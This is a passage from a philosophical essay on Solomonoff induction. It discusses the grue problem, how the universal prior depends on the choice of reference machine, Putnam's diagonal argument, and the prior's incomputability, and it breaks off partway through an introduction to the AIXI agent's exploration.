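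He also claims to solve the problem of old evidence. Astronomers knew about Mercury's irregular orbit long before general relativity explained it. If a reasoner first considers a hypothesis after the evidence is in, it is unclear what prior the hypothesis should have. The universal prior covers every computable hypothesis from the start, including those nobody has thought of, and a theory's weight does not depend on when somebody proposed it. A theory that merely has the data written into it needs a long program, so its weight is low.

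Simplicity seems to offer an answer to Goodman as well. Let 0 stand for a green emerald and 1 for a blue one. In most programming languages, printing zeros forever takes a shorter program than printing zeros up to a certain emerald and ones afterwards, because the second program must also specify when the change comes. If this takes 20 extra bits, "all emeralds are grue" starts with about a millionth of the weight of "all emeralds are green", and the ratio stays the same until t. The infinitely many possible dates cause no difficulty, because the weights of all the grue hypotheses have a finite sum. As observations of green emeralds accumulate, they refute the versions with early dates, and the total weight of the rest shrinks towards zero.

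All of this assumes a machine that has no short instruction for "grue". *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) still lists grue and the comparison with Carnap among the open questions.

Proponents differ in how much they claim. The *Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* says that the prior combines Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the data with Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. It calls the result "completely objective". Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, says more cautiously that Solomonoff partially resolved the problem of finding a valid prior by showing that one distribution can replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions.

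### Does simplicity do any of the work?

Sterkenburg has argued since 2016 that Occam's razor contributes nothing to these guarantees. The proof of dominance requires only that each hypothesis have positive weight, and the loss limits and convergence theorem follow from dominance.

M's convergence does not depend on which hypotheses get the most weight. Suppose that "zeros forever" has weight 2⁻²⁰ and that some very complicated hypothesis has weight 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰. If we swap the two weights, M still dominates every hypothesis and still converges to every computable source, but it may now incur up to 5,000 bits of log loss while learning to expect zeros. The new prior still gives short programs more weight, because it comes from a different universal machine, on which the complicated hypothesis has a short program.

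The link with program length is also loose because the input bits need not come from a fair coin. If we chose them with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, a program's probability would depend on its pattern of bits and not just on its length. Sterkenburg points out that the priors defined in this way form the same class as before. Any predictor that gives a string probability p also corresponds to a code that describes the string in about −log₂ p bits, so every predictor, not just these priors, gives higher probability to strings with shorter descriptions in some code.

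A defender can answer that the weights determine how quickly M learns, even if they don't affect whether it learns. M's extra loss on a source with weight w is at most −log₂ w, so it is small for heavily weighted sources. Hutter shows that no other prior with a short program improves on the weights 2^−K by more than a constant. And infinitely many hypotheses cannot all have the same positive weight, so some must have more weight than others.

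This is a good reason to expect any universal prior to favour a few hypotheses over the rest, but it applies to every ordering of them, including one that puts grue first. Whether M learns quickly from real data, and not just eventually, depends on whether the sources of that data have short programs on the machine we happened to choose.

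## What happens to the universal prior when the reference machine changes

According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Turing machines supply a "universal and essentially objective measure of simplicity", but there are infinitely many universal machines to choose from. The choice can matter a lot, because we can build a machine on which grue is simpler than green.

### A machine with a one-bit program for grue

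As before, let 0 stand for a green emerald and 1 for a blue one, and let t fall just after people examine the hundredth emerald. "All emeralds are grue" then predicts a hundred zeros followed by ones forever. Now modify an ordinary universal machine, with universal prior M, so that it first reads one bit. If the bit is 0, the new machine prints a hundred zeros and then ones forever. If the bit is 1, it runs the ordinary machine on the rest of its input.

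When coin tosses supply the input, each case has a probability of 1/2, so the new prior is

M′(x) = 1/2 × G(x) + 1/2 × M(x),

where G(x) is 1 if the grue sequence begins with x, and 0 otherwise.

The new machine is still universal, because it can run any program of the ordinary machine after reading a 1. Every hypothesis keeps half its old weight, and the grue sequence gains an extra 1/2. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove more generally that mixing a universal prior with any other hypothesis on Solomonoff's list produces another universal prior, provided the original keeps some weight.

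A stricter definition of universality doesn't exclude the grue machine either. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) contrasts two definitions. Kolmogorov's requires only that a machine's shortest programs are never more than a constant longer than any other machine's. Solomonoff's requires that, for each other machine, adding some fixed string before that machine's programs makes the universal machine run them unchanged.

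Suppose M assigns a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1,024, to a run of a hundred zeros, while the grue hypothesis assigns it a probability of 1. After a hundred green emeralds, the odds are therefore 1,024 to 1 in favour of the grue hypothesis, and under M′ the odds that the next emerald is blue are at least as high. Someone who relied on M′ would pay up to 99.9 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if the next emerald is blue.

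If the next emerald is green, the probability of the grue hypothesis drops to zero, and from then on M′ makes exactly the same predictions as M. The difference in their total loss is surprisingly small. M incurs ten bits of log loss on the first hundred emeralds, while M′ incurs only about one, because the grue hypothesis predicted all of them. M′ then incurs about ten bits on emerald 101. This puts it one bit behind M, and it stays exactly one bit behind however many green emeralds follow. But a small difference in total loss doesn't protect someone who bet everything on emerald 101.

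### Choosing the machine first or the data first

We could have used a million emeralds instead of a hundred. Under M, a longer run of zeros is never more probable than a shorter one, so after a million green emeralds the corresponding machine would still make blue at least 1,024 times as probable as green. We could also have given the special sequence a weight of 0.999 instead of 1/2. For any finite record of observations and any prediction about what comes next, infinitely many universal machines yield that prediction.

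The same method can rank any finite list of strings by complexity in any order we choose. We assign the code 0 to the first string, 10 to the second, 110 to the third and so on, and put the one remaining code in front of every ordinary program.

This dependence on the machine is consistent with the convergence theorems, which apply when we choose the machine first. For any given machine, the total extra loss stays below a fixed limit, however much data we collect. But if we choose the amount of data first, there is always some machine that gives the wrong answer after that much data.

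Sterkenburg makes the same distinction for Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose two machines differ by 1,000 bits in the complexity they assign to each beginning of a growing sequence. The difference is ten bits per symbol after 100 symbols, but a thousandth of a bit per symbol after a million, so for any two given machines the complexities per symbol converge. But if we fix the sequence first and then choose the machines, its two complexities can differ by any amount.

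A reasoner has to choose a machine before seeing the data, so it can't use the data to rig the choice. But every reasoner has finite data. Suppose someone will make 1,000 observations of one bit each, and the constant separating their prior from a better one is 2,000 bits. The theorem guarantees that they will lose at most 2,000 bits more than the better prior. Giving every outcome a probability of 1/2 would also meet that bound, since it loses only 1,000 bits in total, so the guarantee is correct but useless to this person. Leike and Hutter similarly point out that a reasoner isn't guaranteed to make fewer than m wrong predictions if the shortest program for the sequence is more than m bits long.

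A larger constant also allows more mistakes. Suppose a predictor uses a mixture of the ordinary prior and a hundred grue-type sequences, which change from zeros to ones after 100 emeralds, 200, and so on up to 10,000. The first sequence gets a weight of 1,023/1,024, the second gets the same fraction of what remains, and so on, which leaves 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for the ordinary prior. If all the emeralds are green, the predictor wrongly predicts a blue one at emerald 101, at emerald 201, and so on, a hundred times in all, each time with odds of at least 1,023 to 1. Its total loss is never more than 1,000 bits above that of M, as the theorem requires.

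For a predictor that only approximates a universal prior, the constant can matter much more. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor trained on data from one machine's universal mixture and tested on sources drawn from another machine's prior. Let c be the constant from the invariance theorem and η the error left over from training. The bound on the predictor's expected total error exceeds the bound for the second machine's own mixture by an amount of order c + 4^c × η. If the approximation is perfect, η is zero and only c remains. If c is 20, the bound multiplies the training error by about a trillion. The actual error may be far smaller than this upper bound, but a useful guarantee would require extremely accurate training.

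### How this differs from Carnap's problem

A machine's basic operations have the same role as basic predicates in Carnap's theory, and in both cases the formal theory permits a choice that favours grue. However, the consequences of a bad choice differ. The table compares c*, in a language whose only predicate is "grue", with the grue machine. In both cases, the hundred emeralds before t are green, and so is every later one.

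| | c* with "grue" | The grue machine |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that emerald 101 is green | 1/102 | at most 1/1,025 |
| Green emeralds needed after t before green is the more probable colour | 101 | 1 |
| Extra log loss, compared with c* for "green" or with M, after 1,000 green emeralds from t onwards | about 480 bits, and still growing | 1 bit |

The universal prior defined by the grue machine is more confidently wrong than c* in the language with only "grue", but it is corrected much sooner. That language cannot express the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, so c* counts each green emerald after t as one more exception to a pattern. A universal prior includes both the green and the grue hypotheses whichever machine defines it, and a single observation can decide between them.

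The last row of the table reflects the fact that any two universal priors dominate each other. The two versions of c* do not, because as a run of green emeralds gets longer, the probability that c* with "grue" gives it becomes an ever smaller fraction of the probability that c* with "green" gives it.

Solomonoff's construction measurably improves on Carnap's because a bad choice of machine adds only a limited amount to the total prediction error. But it doesn't limit how wrong the next prediction can be, and Goodman's question was about that kind of prediction, the color of the next emerald.

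### The search for a natural machine

Nobody would choose the grue machine in practice. It looks like an ordinary machine with an unnecessary part attached. A defender of the universal prior might hope to exclude such machines on principle, but doing so requires a mathematical property that distinguishes them from sensible machines.

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* proposes that unnatural machines are hard to emulate. In its example, an ordinary machine gives a string of a million random bits a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. A "bad" machine prints that string whenever the first input bit is 0 and otherwise behaves like the ordinary machine, so it gives the string a probability above 1/2. The bad machine can emulate the ordinary one after reading a single bit, but the ordinary machine needs a program containing the whole string to emulate the bad one.

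Müller turned this difference into a random walk. After a machine reads one bit, it processes the rest of its input as some other machine would process its entire input, so each bit is a step from one machine to another. The walk moves only to universal machines, and if both values of the next bit lead to one, it chooses between them with equal probability. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, wherever it started, those shares, called a stationary distribution, could serve as weights for the machines. Machines that are hard to emulate would get low weights, and averaging over all machines would yield a prior that didn't depend on any particular one.

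Müller proved that no such distribution exists for the set of all universal machines. His proof constructs an endless series of machines, V₁, V₂, V₃ and so on. Machine Vᵢ reads i bits. If they are all zeros, it continues as an ordinary universal machine; otherwise it continues as the next machine in the series. The probability of moving along the series is 1/2 at the first stage, 3/4 at the second, 7/8 at the third and so on, and the product of all these probabilities is about 0.289. A walk that starts at V₁ has at least that chance of following the series forever without returning, which is enough to make the long-run share of every machine zero. Müller compares the series to a computer virus because each machine mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

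Some smaller collections of machines do have a stationary distribution. In one of Müller's examples, every machine in the collection resets to the same universal machine whenever a certain word appears in its input. But someone has to choose the word and the machine, and different choices give different probabilities.

Müller also gives a reason why no collection of machines can be uniquely natural. If we use any computable rule to rename the output strings of every machine in a collection, the renamed machines emulate one another exactly as the originals did. So if one collection has a stationary distribution, the other has a matching one. Müller illustrates this with a box of gas. Physicists could record its state as a string by listing the particles' positions first or their velocities first, and could write the numbers in many formats. Changing the format renames the states and can change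 which of them have short programs.

Grue is a renaming of this kind. It leaves the first hundred symbols of every output alone and swaps 0 and 1 in all the later ones. The grue sequence now has exactly the programs that "zeros forever" had before. We can't object that the renamed machines have an unnecessary part, because someone who started from them could make the same objection to the originals. Goodman made the same reply to Carnap about definitions.

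Müller concludes from this that every attempt to remove the dependence on a machine must fail. His theorems cover only his own method, and he argues for the wider conclusion but does not prove it. The argument does apply to any criterion based only on how machines emulate one another. A criterion that used facts about the physical world could fall outside the argument, but the resulting prior would depend on evidence.

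Another proposal is to accept only machines with short translations to and from some agreed reference machine. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. The proposal would also accept the grue machine, which needs one extra bit to run the ordinary machine's programs. To run the grue machine's programs, the ordinary machine needs only a short program that prints a hundred zeros and then ones, and a rule for when to use it. The proposal would exclude Müller's million random bits, but not a grue hypothesis with an easily described date, which is too simple to require a long translation.

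In an online discussion of Wei Dai's *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, one participant suggested using a class of languages that all have short interpreters for one another. Another replied that there are infinitely many such classes, and that picking one is as arbitrary as picking a language. The first had also suggested starting from a minimal set of instructions based on NAND, a logical operation from which all the others can be built. The reply was that a language could have a gigabyte-long code for NAND and still have short codes for things that people find complicated.

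Averaging over all the machines doesn't avoid the choice, because we would have to choose weights for them. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that such averages belong to the same class of priors as before. People could also agree on a machine, which *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) calls a "Schelling point", an option people choose because they expect others to choose it. Agreement would make their results comparable whichever machine they chose, even the grue machine.

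Sterkenburg allows that there might be a good independent argument for choosing one universal machine over the others. He points out that the theory can't supply this argument, because its guarantees apply equally to all universal machines. He thinks the argument would look suspiciously like one for a particular inductive bias, of the kind that every ordinary learning method needs.

### Accepting only what holds on every machine

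If no universal machine is special, one option is to trust only the statements that are true for all of them. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, discuss a theory that does this, called "Algorithmic Idealism". One of them defends it, while the other believes in an external physical world. The theory treats facts about observers' states as basic and uses the universal prior to give the chance of each observer's next state. It makes only statistical claims that hold for every universal machine. It also requires the machine to stay the same as more bits arrive, so one cannot choose the data first and the machine afterwards.

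In defence of this approach, McQueen and Müller note that any two universal priors are close to each other. A coin that lands heads 51% of the time makes a run of 1,000 heads about 400 million times as probable as a fair coin does, and the ratio keeps growing with the length of the run. The ratio between two universal priors, by contrast, stays within fixed limits because each prior dominates the other.

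Some useful statements hold on every machine. For example, the probability of another zero approaches 1 as a run of zeros grows. But on the grue machine, another zero is not more probable than a one after a hundred zeros. For any particular finite record, the only claim about the next symbol that holds on every machine is that 0 and 1 both have nonzero probability.

This is a problem for the theory's main example, Boltzmann brains, which form out of random fluctuations and usually disintegrate at once. Algorithmic Idealism implies that an observer's next hundred bits, say, are far more likely to continue its ordinary experience than to show disintegration. But this claim is about one finite state, and with some choice of universal machine, disintegration is more likely.

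McQueen and Müller anticipate part of this difficulty. They say that the theory's predictions are mainly about states that contain a lot of information, and they compare this with perturbation theory, where results hold if some quantity is small. Physicists use such results successfully without defining "small" exactly. The comparison is fair for long-run averages but works less well for single predictions, which can be wrong even when the record is long and the translation between machines is short. A grue machine that switches after the millionth emerald differs from an ordinary machine by only a short program, but after a million green emeralds it still predicts the next one wrongly.

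Algorithmic Idealism also requires that its predictions not depend on how bits encode an observer's state. Its definition of a permitted change of code covers both swapping 0 and 1 throughout and swapping them only after the hundredth bit. A theory that treats these codes alike cannot favour green over grue at any particular date.

### Accepting that the choice is subjective

In his list of open problems, Wei Dai found it confusing that a formal version of Occam's razor should have a free parameter, the reference machine, and asked whether this means that complexity is subjective. Some respondents thought not. One compared the machine to the programming language used for Quicksort, a standard method of sorting lists. Nobody calls Quicksort's running time subjective just because its description leaves the language open. The comparison works for statements about growth, since computer scientists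 usually ignore constant factors when they describe how running time increases with the length of a list. But whether a particular list will be sorted within a second depends on the language and the computer, and a prediction about the next emerald similarly depends on the reference machine.

Others expected evidence to make the choice of machine unimportant. One participant in the discussion wrote that a kilobit of improbability needs only a kilobit of data to offset it. But the competing hypotheses must predict that data differently. If the hypothesis that a coin is two-headed starts out a kilobit less probable than the hypothesis that it is fair, a thousand heads in a row will offset the difference. Green and grue make the same predictions about emeralds observed before t, so even a billion green emeralds before t would not change the odds between them set by the machine.

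On the subjective view, choosing a reference machine is part of choosing a prior. This fits Titelbaum's subjectivism. The subjective view still requires more than coherence, because the prior has to be universal, but it rules out the judgement that Keynes wanted to make about bizarre reasoners. Someone who chose the grue machine in advance and has seen a hundred green emeralds follows the theory correctly by offering odds of 1,000 to 1 on blue.

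Most people would rely on a machine that looks simple to them. One participant in the discussion was confident that the kind of machine Turing used is within a few thousand bits of the "right" version, "whatever that means", and another asked why. At about ten bits per mistake, a few thousand bits is enough for several hundred mistakes as confident as the one about emerald 101, even though it is a small amount of data by modern standards.

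## Putnam's diagonal argument and computable versions of the universal prior

Even after choosing a reference machine, no one could use the universal prior directly, because no program can calculate its predictions. A better definition would not help, because no computable method of prediction learns every computable pattern. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved this in a paper written in the 1950s and published in 1963. He was criticizing Carnap, and thought Carnap should give up inductive logic.

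### A sequence that defeats any given program

Given any program that reads the bits observed so far and gives a probability to each possible next bit, we can build a sequence that the program never learns to predict. At each step, we run the program and choose a next bit to which it gives a probability of at most 1/2. If both bits get exactly 1/2, we choose 0.

The sequence is computable, since we have just described how to compute it. But the program never gives the next bit a probability above 1/2, so it never does better than someone who ignores the data and always says 1/2. (If the program can only approximate its probabilities, we can still always choose a bit whose probability is below 0.6.)

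Here are the first six steps for a predictor that uses the c* rule:

| Bits so far | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 010 | 3/5 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 01010 | 4/7 | 3/7 | 1 |

The resulting sequence alternates between 0 and 1 for every positive, finite value of Carnap's λ, because the bit that has appeared less often so far always gets a probability below 1/2.

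Putnam's argument also covers predictors that take order into account. Carnap therefore could not escape it by blaming this failure on exchangeability, which he came to think does not apply to positions in a series. Suppose we give half the initial weight to c* and half to the hypothesis that the bits will alternate, starting with 0. The new predictor gives 0 a probability of 3/4 at the first step, so the construction begins with 1. That refutes the alternation hypothesis, so all the weight moves to c*, and the whole sequence is 10 followed by 010101 and so on. We could add this sequence as a third hypothesis, but the enlarged predictor would still be a program, so the construction would produce another sequence that it cannot learn.

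How much the diagonal argument matters depends on where the data come from. A child would spot the pattern in the sequence that defeats c*. For a more sophisticated predictor, constructing such a sequence requires running the whole predictor at every step. Few natural processes are likely to do anything like that, but an opponent with a copy of the program could do it easily.

### Putnam's alternative and Carnap's reply

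Putnam thought that scientists escape the problem because their predictions depend on which hypotheses somebody has proposed. He described a method that always predicts with the earliest proposed hypothesis that still fits the data. If people have proposed "always 0" and then "alternating", and the data begin 010, the method drops "always 0" at the second bit and predicts that the next bit will be 1. It will eventually accept and keep any true computable hypothesis that somebody proposes.

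The weak point of Putnam's method is its supply of proposed hypotheses. If a program generates them, the method and the program together form one computable predictor, and Putnam's own construction yields a sequence that the program never proposes. A supply that covered every computable hypothesis would have to be incomputable. Sterkenburg, developing a criticism by Kevin Kelly and others, adds that a Bayesian given the same supply of hypotheses will also find the true one by conditionalization, if it is included. Putnam's method can take in new hypotheses along the way, whereas a prior is complete from the start, but any fixed rule for adding hypotheses turns the method back into a single program. The argument therefore implies that either science can never discover certain computable patterns or science is not itself a computable process.

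Carnap replied in the same 1963 volume. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted Putnam's suggestion that methods might depend on the hypotheses proposed and on their order. Sterkenburg gives more weight to another part of the reply, where Carnap agreed that a method should be computable but denied that it must be able to learn every computable pattern. Carnap argued that a scientist should abandon a hypothesis when somebody proposes a simpler one that fits the data equally well. Scientists might then never accept a true hypothesis, because at every stage they could prefer a simpler rival that the data refute only later.

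This example needs infinitely many rivals that are simpler than the truth. No prior that gives the true hypothesis a positive probability can give all of them at least as much. If the truth starts at 1/1,000, at most 999 other incompatible hypotheses can start as high. A reasoner who conditionalizes on such a prior will therefore eventually learn the truth, so the example gives a Bayesian no reason to accept missing it. A better defence of Carnap is that his aims were modest. He believed that a machine could in many cases calculate how strongly given evidence supports a given hypothesis, but not that it could invent theories.

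Carnap also agreed with Putnam that prediction needs theory, and said that inductive logic would have to move from simple observation languages to theoretical ones. Computability is harder to achieve in theoretical languages. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines languages that contain arithmetic, as the language of physics must. A natural requirement, which Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir adopted in 1982, is that every truth of arithmetic has probability 1. Every falsehood of arithmetic then has probability 0, so a definition of the probabilities in the language of arithmetic would yield a definition of arithmetical truth in the same language, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. The probabilities are therefore not definable in arithmetic, and since definability is a far weaker condition than computability, they are not computable either.

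Gaifman and Snir proposed requiring definability only for the probabilities of the simplest empirical sentences, which determine all the other probabilities. Mercier and colleagues object that this gives up the rich language that was the purpose of the exercise. They instead try requiring probability 1 only for provable sentences, in which case the probabilities can be definable but still not computable.

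### Approximating the prior from below

The mixture of all computable probability measures, one of Solomonoff's 1964 proposals, learns every computable sequence, so by Putnam's argument it is not computable. Levin's version of the universal prior, M, satisfies a weaker condition than computability. Sterkenburg explains this change by analogy with functions on the whole numbers. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions that give an answer for every number. Then the function whose value at n is one more than the nth function's value at n would also be computable, yet it would differ from every function on the list. So no program can list them all. But a program can list all the computable functions if it includes those that run forever on some numbers, because the function defined this way can then be on the list and give no answer at the number where it would otherwise contradict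 the list.

Levin did the same for probabilities by allowing them to sum to less than one and requiring only that they can be approximated from below. To approximate M(x), we run all programs side by side and add a program's probability to the total when it prints x. The total never falls and approaches M(x), but we don't know how close it is, because programs that are still running may print x later.

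Without the missing probability, M would be computable, and Putnam's argument would apply to it. If M(x0) and M(x1) always added up to M(x), and the empty string had probability 1, the probabilities of all strings of a given length would sum to 1. Lower bounds on all but one of them would then give an upper bound on the remaining one, so we could compute M to any desired accuracy.

A prediction, however, is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x), and an estimate of a ratio can rise or fall. Suppose the programs found so far give x1 a total of 3/1,024 and x0 a total of 1/1,024, so the estimated probability of a 1 is 3/4. If an eight-bit program then prints x0, the estimate falls to 3/8, and if a seven-bit program later prints x1, it rises to 11/16. The estimates eventually settle, which makes the predictions limit computable, but we can't tell when they have settled, or even whether the latest estimate is better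 than the one before.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, proved that no procedure can approximate M's predictions from below. Sterkenburg later found a shorter proof, based on Putnam's original version of the argument. Suppose there were such a procedure. We could then build a sequence that starts with 1s and continues with 1s until the procedure shows that M gives another 1 a probability above 1/2. This must happen eventually, because M learns to predict an endless run of 1s. The next symbol is then a 0, followed by more 1s until the procedure again shows a probability above 1/2 for another 1, then another 0, and so on. The sequence is computable, but M gives each of its infinitely many 0s a probability below 1/2. This contradicts the theorem that M learns every computable sequence.

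Leike and Hutter worked out how computable several versions of the prior are:

| Prior | Probability of a string | Prediction of the next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| c* (for comparison) | computable | computable |
| M | can be approximated from below | limit computable |
| M, rescaled so that no probability is missing | limit computable | limit computable |
| M, counting only programs that print forever | not even limit computable on some machines | not even limit computable on some machines |

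The last version is harder because watching a program does not, in general, reveal whether it will keep printing forever. Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal is useless if an ordinary computer cannot approximate it, so any ideal must at least be limit computable. The predictions of M are limit computable.

Sterkenburg shows that there is also no best predictor among the limit-computable ones. With an oracle for the halting problem, we could calculate M's predictions and choose the less probable bit each time. The resulting sequence is limit computable, but M never learns to predict it. The same construction works at every higher level of computability, with a stronger oracle.

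Limit computability is also of little use to someone who has to predict by a deadline, because they must stop the calculation at some point and use the current estimate. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and it fails on some computable sequence. Allowing more time for each new symbol doesn't help, because the rule for doing so is part of the program. If no program could decide when to stop, people cannot carry out the method by computation.

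### Where convergence fails

Even for M itself, convergence "with probability 1" allows exceptions. In 2007 Hutter and Andrej Muchnik found a universal prior that does not converge to 1/2 on a certain sequence, even though the sequence passes every computable test of being a series of fair coin tosses. Tor Lattimore and Hutter later showed that every universal prior fails on some such sequence, if we also count errors in the probability of the symbol that does not appear. Saarinen's Amsterdam master's thesis, *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (2025), proves similar results for other computable sources in which each symbol's probability always stays a fixed distance away from 0 and 1, such as a coin that lands heads 70% of the time.

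One of Saarinen's constructions resembles Putnam's. It adds a 0 to the sequence if M gives the resulting string no more probability than the true source does, and a 1 otherwise. M therefore never gives the sequence more probability than the source does, which is enough to make the sequence count as random.

These exceptions are less serious than the ones Putnam's argument creates for computable predictors. Together they have probability zero under the true source, and no program can print any of them. M still learns every computable sequence. But the exceptions mean that a reasoner watching a particular series of tosses cannot conclude that M's predictions will approach the true probabilities just because the series looks random in every testable way.

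### Two good replies that do not fit together

The two best-known problems with the universal prior are that it depends on the reference machine and that nobody can compute it. Defenders answer the first by saying that any two universal priors almost certainly converge, and the second by saying that we can use a computable approximation. Sterkenburg reports an argument by Neth that defenders can't give both answers at once, because the approximations need not converge.

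Putnam's diagonal argument shows why the convergence theorem can fail to apply to two computable approximations of the universal prior. If an approximation is a proper probability measure, it gives the first n bits of its own unlearnable sequence a probability of at most 1/2ⁿ, so it gives the whole sequence a probability of zero. Another approximation can give the same sequence a positive probability, and the two then differ on which sequences are possible.

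The two predictors described earlier show what can happen. Let P be c*, and let Q give half its weight to c* and half to the hypothesis that the bits alternate forever. Both then observe ten alternating bits:

| | Probability under P that the bits alternate forever | Probability under Q |
|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 0 | 0.5 |
| After 0101010101 | 0 | 0.9996 |

Their largest disagreement has grown from 0.5 to almost 1, although both have updated correctly on the same data. If the bits keep alternating, P will keep giving each next bit a probability of about 1/2, while Q's probability for it will approach 1. A single break in the pattern would make them agree completely, but Q's initial probability that the pattern never breaks is 1/2.

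Nielsen and Stewart (2021) proved in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that if one prior gives positive probability to an event that another rules out, the first must also give positive probability to polarization, in which shared evidence drives the two towards maximal disagreement. At that limit, some event is practically certain under one and practically impossible under the other.

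Changing the reference machine can produce such a pair of approximations. Suppose we save computing time by ignoring every hypothesis whose code is longer than 1,000 bits. A hypothesis with a 900-bit code on one machine may need 1,100 bits on another, so only the first approximation includes it. With enough data, the choice of machine has little effect on the universal prior's own predictions, but more data cannot restore a hypothesis that the cut-off removed. The approximation loses that hypothesis's predictions unless another hypothesis happens to supply them.

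Requiring all acceptable approximations to agree about what has probability zero would restore convergence among them. But each approximation gives probability zero to its own unlearnable sequence, so the others would have to rule out that sequence too. They would then share an assumption about the world that goes beyond its being computable, and the universal prior was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

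A defender may object that the approximations are only tools. Someone who uses 3.14 for π does not believe that π is exactly 3.14, and two people who round it differently do not disagree about its value. Similarly, a reasoner's real probabilities could be those of M, while the computer's output only approximates them.

The comparison with π is imperfect because no program can calculate how far an estimate of M's prediction is from the true value, whereas we know that 3.14 is within 0.002 of π and can always calculate more digits. It is also unclear what would make M the prior of a physical reasoner. Two robots could run the same program and always make the same bets, yet one could be labelled as approximating the universal prior of an ordinary machine and the other as approximating that of a grue machine. Nothing in the robots' behaviour or construction would make either label true. If there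 are facts about which prior a robot has, they presumably concern what it computes and how it acts, and these fit a computable prior at least as well as M.

### Is the ideal a useful standard?

Solomonoff accepted that his prior M was incomputable and proposed it as a "gold standard" for systems that learn. Philosophers defend other ideals in a similar way. Perhaps nobody's beliefs are perfectly consistent, but people can still aim for consistency and come closer to it. Standard approximations of M likewise get closer to it as we allow longer programs and more running time, and in the limit they recover it exactly. One might even see progress in machine learning as a slow approach to this ideal.

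Sterkenburg objects that every computable method counts as an approximation of the universal prior for some machine. For c*, we can build a universal machine that behaves like c* when its input begins with 0. If the input begins with 1, the machine requires another thousand zeros before it runs any other program. An approximation that considers only codes of up to 1,000 bits then makes exactly the predictions of c*, and its predictions never reflect the alternating pattern in 010101…. The method that always assigns probability 1/2 is an approximation of some universal prior in the same sense.

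The advice to approximate the universal prior excludes no computable method until we specify which machine to use and which approximations count as good early on. The theory gives no reason to prefer one machine over another. It also doesn't rank the approximations, because every computable one loses the guarantee of learning all computable patterns. Sterkenburg thinks the advice then amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible, and that designers would do better to examine the assumptions their learning methods inevitably make.

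Sterkenburg applies this to a 2025 study of neural networks by Chris Mingard and colleagues. They set a network's parameters at random and recorded which functions it computed. Functions that a standard compression method can describe briefly turned up far more often than others, and the team saw a similarity to Solomonoff's prior. Sterkenburg finds this interesting as evidence of a particular bias in these networks. But he doubts that calling the bias a stand-in for the universal prior adds anything to the explanation of why the networks learn well, which requires knowing what kinds of data the bias suits.

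The defence is stronger if we treat M as a standard for reasoners with unlimited computing power rather than as a method we could carry out. Putnam's argument is not an objection to such reasoners, because they don't need a computable method. On any data, M's total loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant, so no real system can beat M by much in the long run.

We can sometimes show that a real system falls short of this level. Suppose a predictor has lost a million bits on some data, and somebody then finds a 10,000-bit program that prints all of it. M's loss is at most 10,000 bits, so the predictor did at least 990,000 bits worse than M. But there is no general way to show that a system reaches this level, because someone may always find a shorter program. M's loss also depends on the reference machine, so a difference of only a few thousand bits means little.

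Unlimited computing power also removes the original reason for preferring M to simpler ideals. Sterkenburg points out that someone who no longer cares about computability could use Solomonoff's mixture of all computable measures, which also learns every computable pattern and whose probabilities add up to one. An unlimited reasoner could do better than either mixture. Someone who can find out which programs halt could also learn the sequence that defeats M, by including it as one more hypothesis. M is therefore an ideal for such a reasoner only if the world contains nothing that machines can't compute.

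## AIXI, an ideal agent built on the universal prior

Solomonoff's method only makes predictions. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended it to an agent, AIXI, which uses a universal prior to predict the results of each course of action and takes the one with the highest expected reward. Nobody can compute its choices, but AI theorists use it as a model of a very capable agent. The choice of reference machine can harm AIXI far more than it harms a predictor, because an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, while a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted.

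### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI interacts with its environment in steps. At each step it takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ (gamma) of 0.99, for example, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as one now. The value of a series of rewards is

(1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …).

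The factor 1 − γ keeps values between 0 and 1, so a reward of 0.5 at every step has a value of 0.5.

An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each percept, given all the actions and percepts so far. AIXI's hypotheses are the environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. This is Solomonoff's list with the agent's actions as an extra input. AIXI's prior, ξ, is a weighted mixture of these environments, and the weights depend on the reference machine as they do in Solomonoff's prior.

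To evaluate an action, AIXI considers every percept that might follow, weights it by its probability under ξ, and assumes that it will choose in the same way at every later step. If V(h) is the value of the best course of action after history h, then

V(h) = the highest expected value, over all actions a, of (1 − γ)r + γV(hae),

where e is the next percept, r is the reward it contains, and hae is the history extended by a and e. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected value. If several actions tie, it may take any of them.

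### Actions the agent never tries

Suppose that AIXI has two levers. The left one always gives a reward of 0.5. The right one always gives a reward of 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad. AIXI assigns a probability of 0.1 to the right lever being good, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

If a bad lever does no lasting harm, pulling it once is a cheap experiment. AIXI has a 10% chance of finding a lever worth 1, and a 90% chance of losing one reward before it goes back to the left lever. The value of trying is therefore

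0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.5 ≈ 0.55,

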